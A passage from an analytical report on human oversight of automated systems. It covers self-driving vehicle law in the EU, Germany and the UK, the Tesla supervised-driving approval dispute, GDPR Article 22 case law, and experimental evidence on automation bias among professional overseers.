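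| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised self-driving entity, with a user-in-charge or a licensed operator | The entity must be reputable and solvent; the user must be able to take over on request | A level of safety set by careful and competent human drivers |

Regulation 2022/1426 is the kind of implementing act that Article 109 now covers. As adopted in 2022, it lets manufacturers obtain type-approval for fully automated vehicles in a few uses, such as shuttles within a predefined area, lorries on a fixed route between two depots, and cars that park themselves. Most of its requirements concern the driving system, which must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in and adapt to the traffic around it. If the system cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics or rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of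 its passengers.

An approval authority can partly test whether a vehicle responds to relevant human reasons by changing one fact at a time. For example, a dummy child steps off the kerb in one run and stays on the pavement in the next, and the vehicle should make an emergency stop only in the first. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, tracking requires this kind of difference in behaviour. The type-approval regulation is still narrower than tracking because it covers only reasons of safety and traffic law. A shuttle can therefore comply even if it disturbs a resident by waiting under their bedroom window every night with its lights on.

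The EU regulation's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics probably came from Germany. Rule 9 of the German ethics commission's 2017 report contained the ban, and the German parliament put it into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The EU regulation included it a year later in very similar wording, which is distinctive enough to make German influence plausible. None of the regulation's requirements resembles the Delft theory as closely.

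The regulation's approach to human oversight is almost the reverse of the AI Act's. It defines an on-board operator and a remote intervention operator, but a vehicle needs one only if the manufacturer's safety concept relies on one, so nobody has to watch over a shuttle that the manufacturer can show is safe without an operator. A remote operator may request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, but may not drive it. The manufacturer is responsible for the system, but the regulation does not require any individual at the company to recognise that others may blame them.

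The global regulation also relies on manufacturers. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in Geneva in June 2026, after joint work led by China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. It gives manufacturers duties on safety management, documentation, testing and safety after vehicles are on the road, and prescribes audits to check compliance. A global technical regulation does not bind companies directly. Governments that vote for one must start their own procedure for adopting it, but they control the result. China's forthcoming national standard adds training and disclosure for users to prevent misuse and over-reliance. This is useful for tracing because a manufacturer's safety file does not help the person in the car understand the vehicle.

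### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch the function off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. Under a 2022 ordinance, the supervisor must have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant subject, a driving licence, and training on the vehicle.

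When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it needs the supervisor's approval to proceed. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line, the vehicle must first stop safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle may proceed. But if the manoeuvre would endanger an oncoming cyclist, the vehicle must refuse it even if the supervisor approves.

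The vehicle's behaviour here depends on the reasons of the authority that painted the line, the supervisor who judges that the line serves no purpose behind a broken-down lorry, and the cyclist. The 2020 expert group had suggested referring such exceptions to a human, and the German Act adds a check on that human. The Act still narrows tracking, because safety is the only one of the cyclist's reasons that counts, but none of the other three sets of rules combines human judgement and machine behaviour so closely.

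The Road Traffic Act also meets the tracing condition better than the AI Act does. It gives the supervisor personal duties, including deciding on proposed manoeuvres, switching the function off when the vehicle signals the need, and contacting the passengers after a safety stop. These duties give supervisors the means to recognise that others may hold them responsible, which a deployer's overseer under Article 26 of the AI Act may lack. Workload is the weak point, because the Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, and someone handling six stopped shuttles at once may approve manoeuvres hastily.

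### Britain's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, but its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a useful comparison because it divides responsibility explicitly. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in case they need to intervene immediately. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting this test.

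The user-in-charge is the person who can take over, if the car's design requires one. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence because of how it drives. They become responsible again once the car has signalled them to take over and they have had adequate time to do so. If the design requires no such person, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

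The immunity prevents one kind of scapegoating, convicting a passenger for something the software did. It also moves responsibility from a person to a company, although the tracing condition requires an identified human being. Individuals can still be liable under the Act in one respect. A company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds safety information, and responsible managers may be guilty too. These managers have every reason to know they are responsible, but their responsibility covers honest reporting, not how the car behaves at a crossing.

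The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles for the vehicle's behaviour, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act refers only to a level of safety, which a vehicle might reach on average by being much better than people on motorways and somewhat worse around cyclists at dusk. A duty to respond as a careful and competent driver would come close to tracking, because such drivers respond to many reasons. They slow down outside a school, for example, and wait for someone who is struggling with a pushchair. Much will depend on how ministers write the principles. In 2025 the government was aiming to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

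### A driver who need not touch the wheel

A car that needs someone to watch the road is not self-driving under the British test. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" fails that test because the driver must supervise while it steers, brakes and accelerates in towns and on motorways. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, classifies it as driver assistance and emphasises that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps looking away, the system warns them and eventually locks them out of the system temporarily.

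RDW approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026, for now only in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme covered over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. Tesla needed an exemption because the system does not fully comply with existing rules, chiefly UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, an applicant for an exemption must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the current rules require. One country can then approve it provisionally and others can recognise that approval, while a committee of member states votes on whether to allow it throughout the EU.

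Human oversight matters more for this system than for a driverless shuttle. Traficom's Jukka Juhola describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as "the system's primary means of risk management". But the Commission does not have to take Article 14 of the AI Act into account, because it would authorise the system through an implementing act under Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858, the type-approval law. The AI Act's clauses on cars cover only delegated acts under that law and implementing acts under the vehicle safety law.

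### Sweden's objection and Denmark's answer

The version that RDW approved let drivers set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, so it could drive at up to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In a letter of 30 April that Reuters obtained, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed this function (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). It said that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the committee, was still working out its position in June.

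Tesla did not answer Reuters, but Traficom said the margin is meant to give the driver some flexibility when the system misreads a speed limit and would otherwise go too slowly. According to Tesla, a car that keeps strictly to the limit could also disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding.

The point about misread signs has some merit, since a car that reads an 80 sign as 30 is not responding to any person's reasons. But a 50% margin would only raise that car's speed to 45, and a driver who is late for work can also use the margin when the car has read the sign correctly. Traficom acknowledges that it enables intentional speeding. Tesla's system also has a separate function that adapts the speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain, which addresses possible misreadings more directly than the margin does.

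The argument about traffic flow is even weaker, because it gives weight to a habit that the public authorities have forbidden. The 2020 expert group had also ruled out efficiency as a reason for breaking traffic rules.

Denmark and Estonia recognised the Dutch approval anyway. A spokesperson for the Danish road authority said that drivers are fully responsible when they use the system, including for keeping to speed limits. An Estonian official still had concerns about speeding but gave much the same reason. Both answers address tracing by identifying who is responsible. They do not resolve the Swedish objection, which is about tracking, because the car will still have driven past the school at 75 even if police know whom to fine.

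Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Germany's transport ministry considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the whole task of driving. Germany sought a compromise, and Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which should help drivers understand their role. The two sides also agreed on a margin of 10%, which Germany agreed to support in the EU procedure.

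According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), by early December the margin over the detected speed limit was capped at 10% and reset to zero each time the driver started the car. Drivers also had to hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, and the system warned inattentive drivers earlier. The car now keeps to the detected limit unless the driver chooses otherwise for that trip, and it will go no faster than 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. This brings it much closer to the public authorities' reasons. It still cannot detect whether a driver raises the margin because the car misread a sign or because they are in a hurry, and the Swedish Transport Administration had asked for the function to be removed altogether.

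### What the safety council asked and what RDW answered

The safety council ETSC raised a broader objection in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), sent six days after the approval. It asked for evidence that the system makes roads safer than compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking already do. It also asked how the sensors respond to a driver holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows reactions, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. American accident investigators had recently concluded that such over-reliance contributed to two fatal crashes.

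RDW replied to its critics after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's experts checked Tesla's statistics, which compared cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that did not have it. Tesla must now report monthly instead of yearly. RDW also changed its description of the system from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe", which is closer to what the exemption requires.

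ETSC had also asked about American investigations into cars that ran red lights or failed to warn drivers of faulty cameras. RDW had already pointed out that European and American cars run different software and so are not directly comparable. That is a fair reply, but the same objection applies to Tesla's advertising. As Lambert notes, the company's German website still advertised the system as seven times safer than human drivers, a figure based on a comparison with an estimated US average.

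RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". That is some 600 kilometres per car, too little to show whether drivers grow complacent over months. The total distance is also too short to show much about deaths. At the Dutch rate of roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, ordinary driving over that distance would lead to about 0.1 deaths on average.

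Complacency matters because RDW attributes the system's safety to its strict monitoring of the driver. Sensors can check a driver's eyes and hands, but the tracing condition also requires understanding. Traficom notes that drivers must be ready to intervene before the system asks them to, and must anticipate its mistakes because it sometimes reacts faster than they can. It was also concerned that drivers have to get their hands onto a wheel that may already be turning. The agency concluded that users need more information before any approval in Finland. The Dutch approval therefore keeps the driver as an identified human but narrows what the driver has to understand.

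ETSC wrote to most of the EU's transport ministers in June, urging them not to recognise the approval yet. Among other questions, it asked who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes independently and publishes its findings. According to ETSC (2026), RDW said on 1 July that it would contact the authorities of the country concerned to discuss the situation. That may work well between regulators, but it doesn't oblige anyone to explain to the victims or the public what happened.

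### The vote still to come

EU-wide approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gives 15 December as the new date for the next meeting, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) treats a vote that day as possible but not certain. ETSC objects to both the timing and the forum. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticises a decision by "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". The committee's members do represent their governments, but other road users have little chance to hear or answer the arguments there.

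Twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, including Italy but not Germany. Recognition does not commit a state to vote in favour. Estonia, for example, recognised the approval before deciding how to vote. France has announced that it will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The Commission was preparing a draft decision but, Jakobi reports, said in a letter that further technical changes were needed to resolve safety concerns. *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless hoped for approval in December.

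If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it will lapse after six months. If the committee approves it, the Commission must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any manufacturer could then sell cars that drive hands-off in town under the driver's supervision, so the dispute over a few kilometres per hour would affect many more cars than Tesla's.

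## Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. A garden centre that ranks job applicants with software is therefore already subject to it, while Article 14 will not apply to the centre until December 2027. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals and depends on whether a person took part in the particular decision. Regulators and courts have had to work out how much that person must do, and regulators say the involvement must be "meaningful".

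### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, it works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

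An organisation may still leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can then obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A human can therefore be involved at two points. If someone takes part before the decision is made, the decision falls outside Article 22. If software decides alone under one of the exceptions, a human gets involved only afterwards, when the affected person asks. Article 22 does not state what the human must know in either case.

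### More than a token gesture

Europe's data-protection authorities filled part of that gap in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). Under these non-binding guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies software-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

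The guidelines also warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Organisations have a reason to try, because a human reviewer takes a decision outside the ban and may also remove the duty to give people meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. That duty is certain to apply only when software decides alone, so an applicant rejected by a person may have fewer rights than one rejected by a machine.

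Suppose the garden centre's recruiter spends two minutes on each of 240 applications and lets the ranking decide the other 360. The Article 29 Working Party lists denying someone a job opportunity among the effects that could be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It would count the recruiter as involved in 240 decisions and the other 360 as solely automated, even though she could have opened any of those files. Unless an exception applies, the company broke the law each time it rejected one of those 360 applicants.

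For the 240, she has to know about the applicants but not necessarily about the tool, because "competence to change the decision" could mean competence in hiring. She may never learn that the software fails to read the second page of a CV, but if she considers all the relevant data, she will read that page herself.

A reviewer who always agrees with the software is harder to classify. In Baum and Laux's terms, even a routine sign-off makes the person a necessary part of the process if it is compulsory. The guidelines also require actual influence. But one would expect a hundred approvals in a row both from a careful reviewer with a good tool and from a reviewer who isn't reading. To tell them apart, one has to ask whether the reviewer would have objected to a wrong recommendation. This question has the same counterfactual form as the tracking condition, but applies to the person instead of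 the machine.

In one of several rulings on ride-hailing drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered in April 2023 whether Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without meaningful human involvement. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic or made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. The ruling puts the burden of proof on the company, which is sensible because drivers cannot see how it reviews their cases.

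### When the score is already the decision

The person involved in a decision may work for a different organisation from the one that runs the software, as in the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

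The Court of Justice of the EU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that where a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

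The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not, because it lacks the information. One organisation would then have the knowledge while another made the decision, much as in the 2018 paper's military case. The Court therefore gave the applicant a right to an explanation from the company that has the knowledge. The ruling does not require anyone at that company to recognise that others may blame them, so it narrows the tracing condition to requiring an answerable organisation.

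The judgment makes it harder to use a loan officer's nominal involvement to avoid the rules on automated decisions, but it sets no standard for what the officer must know or do. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites it as a case in which the Court ruled that meaningful human intervention contributes to fair decisions, which reads a good deal into the judgment. The Court lists human intervention among the safeguards that must accompany an automated decision and mentions fair processing separately, but it never examines what would make an intervention meaningful.

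Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of the factual finding about refusals. If a bank's officers often lent to people with low scores, the bank would probably not be drawing strongly on the scores, and the same score would no longer count as a decision. But a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence that a bank draws strongly on the score, because officers who examined every application independently might still refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the score were accurate.

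### Two legislatures return to the question

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not require the human to have authority, competence or all the relevant data. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement, so they could add such requirements or accept minimal involvement.

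The British Act also imposes weaker consequences for leaving the human out. It generally allows solely automated decisions if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer that fails the regulators' standard, which is now law, may therefore only need to set up an appeals procedure. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British garden centre could let its tool reject all 600 applicants overnight if it offered the required safeguards and used no sensitive data.

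In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to describe solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions. The change was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU that appeared to have dropped this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions.

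The compromise loosened the exception for contracts. Under the recital in the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. If several automated options are equally effective, the company must choose the less intrusive one. The Article 29 Working Party had taken the stricter view that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if any other effective and less intrusive means exists, which could include a human. The recital does not describe what a human reviewer must do.

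None of this is law yet, and Article 22 remains as it was in 2018. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and negotiations cannot begin until it does, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

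### The six questions applied

The grades depend on when the human becomes involved. The middle column follows the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, and the last column follows the wording of Article 22(3), which covers contracts and consent.

| Question | A human takes part in the decision | Software decides and a human intervenes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reasons count? | Narrowed: the reviewer's | Narrowed: the reviewer's, after hearing the affected person |
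| Must behaviour vary with those reasons? | Narrowed: the reviewer can change the decision, but the software need not respond | Narrowed: someone can intervene afterwards |
| Does the text identify at least one person? | Kept: someone with authority and competence | Narrowed: only if the affected person asks |
| Must they understand the system? | Narrowed: they must be competent to change the decision | Left out |
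| Must they recognise that others may hold them responsible? | Left out | Left out |
| Where in the chain may they stand? | Narrowed: at the decision | Narrowed: after the decision |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the affected person add reasons of their own, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. An applicant rejected by a garden centre could tell it about ten years of running a community garden, which neither the hiring tool nor the recruiter had noticed. This only helps people who know they can contest the decision and are willing to do so, and Article 22(3) does not oblige the company to change its decision.

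The British definition is no stronger than the guidelines on any of the six questions, and it is weaker on understanding because the statute does not mention competence.

### Taking part and supervising

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can supervise the system that produces such decisions. Baum and Laux class the oversight in Article 14 as corrective. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22, by contrast, as requiring a human whose contribution is necessary for the decision.

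An organisation can meet one requirement and fail the other. Even if the provider of the garden centre's ranking tool supplies every ability listed in Article 14, the 360 unread applications will still be a problem under Article 22. Conversely, a loan officer might interview every applicant and treat a credit score as one factor among several. Her decisions are not solely automated, and the score is probably not a decision in the SCHUFA sense. But if the score's provider tells her nothing about how to interpret it or when it is unreliable, the provider will breach Article 14 once that article applies, because Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

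Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports advice from the researcher Cornelia Kutterer that organisations preparing for the AI Act can take cues from the GDPR's "meaningful" level of involvement. The GDPR standard is most helpful for choosing who should oversee a system, because the guidelines and the AI Act both call for authority and competence. It is less helpful for deciding what that person should do. Someone who reviews every case closely may miss a fault that shows up only across hundreds of cases, while monitoring the whole system well may not involve taking part in any individual decision.

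### An older source for the same word

The idea behind Article 22 is older than the debate on autonomous weapons. A French law of 1978 prohibited administrative and private decisions based solely on an automated profile of someone's personality, and the EU's 1995 data-protection directive contained a direct predecessor of Article 22. Once a law bans decisions made "solely" by machine, organisations have an incentive to add a person who does nothing, so regulators need a word such as "meaningful" to exclude that kind of involvement. The NGO Article 36 needed such a word in the weapons debate for much the same reason.

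The dates also make it unlikely that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 paper influenced the guidelines. Privacy International (2017), commenting on the draft, had already quoted and supported the sentence about fabricating human involvement. The Article 29 Working Party adopted the final text on 6 February 2018, a few weeks before the paper came out. The dates alone cannot rule out influence from the paper's theory, which was circulating earlier, or from the weapons campaign's phrase, which was five years old by then. But the passage on token gestures cites only the regulators' own guidance on impact assessments, and it does not mention systems that respond to reasons or people who know that others may blame them.

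Scholars have since brought the two debates together. Corrêa and colleagues begin their legal history of human oversight with autonomous weapons and cite the 2018 paper for the argument from moral responsibility. Their history shows how researchers now explain human oversight, but it doesn't establish where the regulators found their wording in 2017. Under the tests for uptake, the shared word "meaningful" is only a resemblance. It is most likely a coincidence, as both groups had seen people put in front of a machine for show. The British phrase "meaningful human involvement" plausibly comes from the data-protection guidelines, which use "meaningful" and "human involvement" in the same sentence.

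## Whether overseers can do what the law expects, and how compliance is checked

A law can require a company to appoint a competent person and let them override an AI system. Article 14 of the AI Act largely assumes that this person will notice the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption with recruiters, bankers and radiologists. Informed people who could override the system often missed its errors, though some trusted the AI too little rather than too much.

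### Recruiters and bankers who knew that the AI discriminated

The experiment closest to the situation in Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to make twelve choices each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

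About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality to predict performance, and strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that the researchers trained without those two characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

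These participants knew the system's main limitation and were free to ignore its advice, which is much of what Article 14(4) requires. Yet they relied on the discriminatory AI as much as on the fair one. Even when either AI graded one applicant far above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This small influence still affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women: other things being equal, a woman was chosen over a man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this gap, while the generic AI turned it into a bias against women, mainly among male participants, and also made Italians less likely to be chosen. Participants seem to have been largely unaware of these effects. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, and their reported reliance on the AI did not match how often they followed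 it.

The generic AI gave gender high importance, so it would probably have discriminated much more if it had made the choices alone. Participants reduced the discrimination by ignoring most of its advice, but they also lost most of its accuracy. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 units for every 100 they lent, whereas the AI's own choices would have returned 120. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, calls this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate.

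The way participants were paid limits what we can learn about oversight from the experiment. They earned money for picking good performers but not for being fair, and they would have earned the most by obeying the discriminatory AI. They had knowledge and power but no particular reason to protect applicants, so they may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Real recruiters may be in the same position. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that interviewees put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

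### Radiologists who trusted too much

Radiologists made the opposite mistake in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct so that the product would seem reliable, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

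When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. All of them had the mammogram in front of them and could overrule the suggestion without penalty.

The very experienced readers correctly rated nearly half of the 12 mammograms that an AI acting alone would have got wrong, but they also misjudged some that the AI had right. The figures imply that they were correct on roughly 71% of the 40 mammograms, compared with about 62% for inexperienced readers and 70% for the AI's suggestions alone. Adding an expert to the AI therefore barely changed the number of wrong ratings, though it changed which patients received them. That may still be worthwhile oversight if the expert catches the more dangerous errors, but we can't tell from the percentages whether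 this happened.

The radiologists trusted the AI and the recruiters and bankers didn't, perhaps partly because the radiologists started with ten correct suggestions, while the others never learned whether the AI's advice was any good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did annotation work with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An overseer who has to fill in a form to justify each override also faces extra effort.

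Other results are more encouraging. In one comparison, recruiters compiled lists of candidates with a fairer gender balance than an AI did, and recruiters working with the AI did best. It helped them to see the AI's suggestions first and then search for more candidates themselves, which suggests that people benefit from having more to do than approve or reject. Training may also help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower at the higher level. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

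Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the three other studies with such experts found only weak bias. These results are only partly reassuring, because Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task and showed a very large effect.

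### Does awareness of the bias reduce it?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which providers could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They argue for a stricter reading, under which providers would have to take measures that make the bias less likely and check that those measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

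The experiments described so far do not test awareness of automation bias itself. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that the AI was biased, which is different from knowing that they themselves might defer to it. A 2000 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues comes closer. Participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who received training about automation bias were less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid had not flagged. Working in pairs reduced neither type of error. This is discouraging for the two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5), although that check requires the two people to verify the match separately.

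*Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these two kinds of mistake errors of commission and errors of omission. The garden centre's recruiter commits the first kind if she rejects a good applicant because the tool gave him a low score. She commits the second if, because no alert appeared, she fails to notice that the tool never read page two of his CV. A warning to doubt what is on the screen gives her less help in noticing what is missing from it.

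Awareness also leaves many causes of the bias in place. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, interface design and whether people are accountable for the outcome. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a frictionless interface, or an organisation that treats the AI as an authority, can give users the impression that checking is unnecessary. The provider controls the interface and the manual, but the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14(4)(b) places its duty on the provider alone. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose competent people and support them, and Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by reading this duty as including awareness of automation bias wherever the deployer controls its causes. That reading seems right, but no court has confirmed it yet.

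Of the causes on this list, accountability matters most for the tracing condition. If people check more carefully when they know others may hold them responsible, Article 14's omission of this could weaken oversight as well as tracing. But Sterz and colleagues warn that the same knowledge could also make people reluctant to override the system.

Changing the task looks more promising than a warning. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they must decide before they see its recommendation. In the garden centre, the recruiter would read each CV and mark it "interview" or "reject" before seeing the score. She could not do this properly in the 48 seconds she has for each applicant, so the company would have to give her more time or fewer applicants.

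Explanations are a less reliable remedy. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out from scratch, but can increase it in other cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Article 14(4)(c) mentions interpretation tools as a way to help overseers understand the output. A provider could therefore add such a tool to comply with item (c) and worsen the over-reliance that item (b) addresses.

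Overseers can also rely too little on AI. Article 14 does not mention this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, and a stern warning about over-reliance might have made the Joint Research Centre's bankers ignore even more good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep decisions in human hands. They point out that these errors may harm people other than the overseer, including the person the decision is about. A patient, for example, gains little from a doctor's freedom to reject a correct diagnosis.

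### What the Spanish guide tells companies to do

AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, recommends in its guide to Article 14 that providers counter automation bias by building in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live, and again during training, to see whether overseers notice the errors. In the guide's insulin pump example, the doctor has to spot an unsuitable dose, mark it as an error and enter the correct one.

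Testing overseers with planted errors is a much better response to Article 14(4)(b) than a warning in a manual, because it measures what overseers do. It is also the closest thing in oversight practice to a test of tracking, since the deployer finds out whether the human and the machine together would behave differently if the recommendation were wrong. But it covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. If the provider of the CV-ranking tool never considered that an employer might care about gardening, no planted error will show whether the recruiter notices when the tool overlooks an applicant who gardens.

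AESIA allows the forced-error mode only in test environments, because an error planted during real use could affect a real decision. Overseers will therefore usually know that they are being tested, and may be more alert than usual. Airports avoid this problem in baggage screening by using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and identifies them to the screener immediately afterwards. A recruitment tool could do the same with fictitious applicants, as long as it removed them before invitations were sent.

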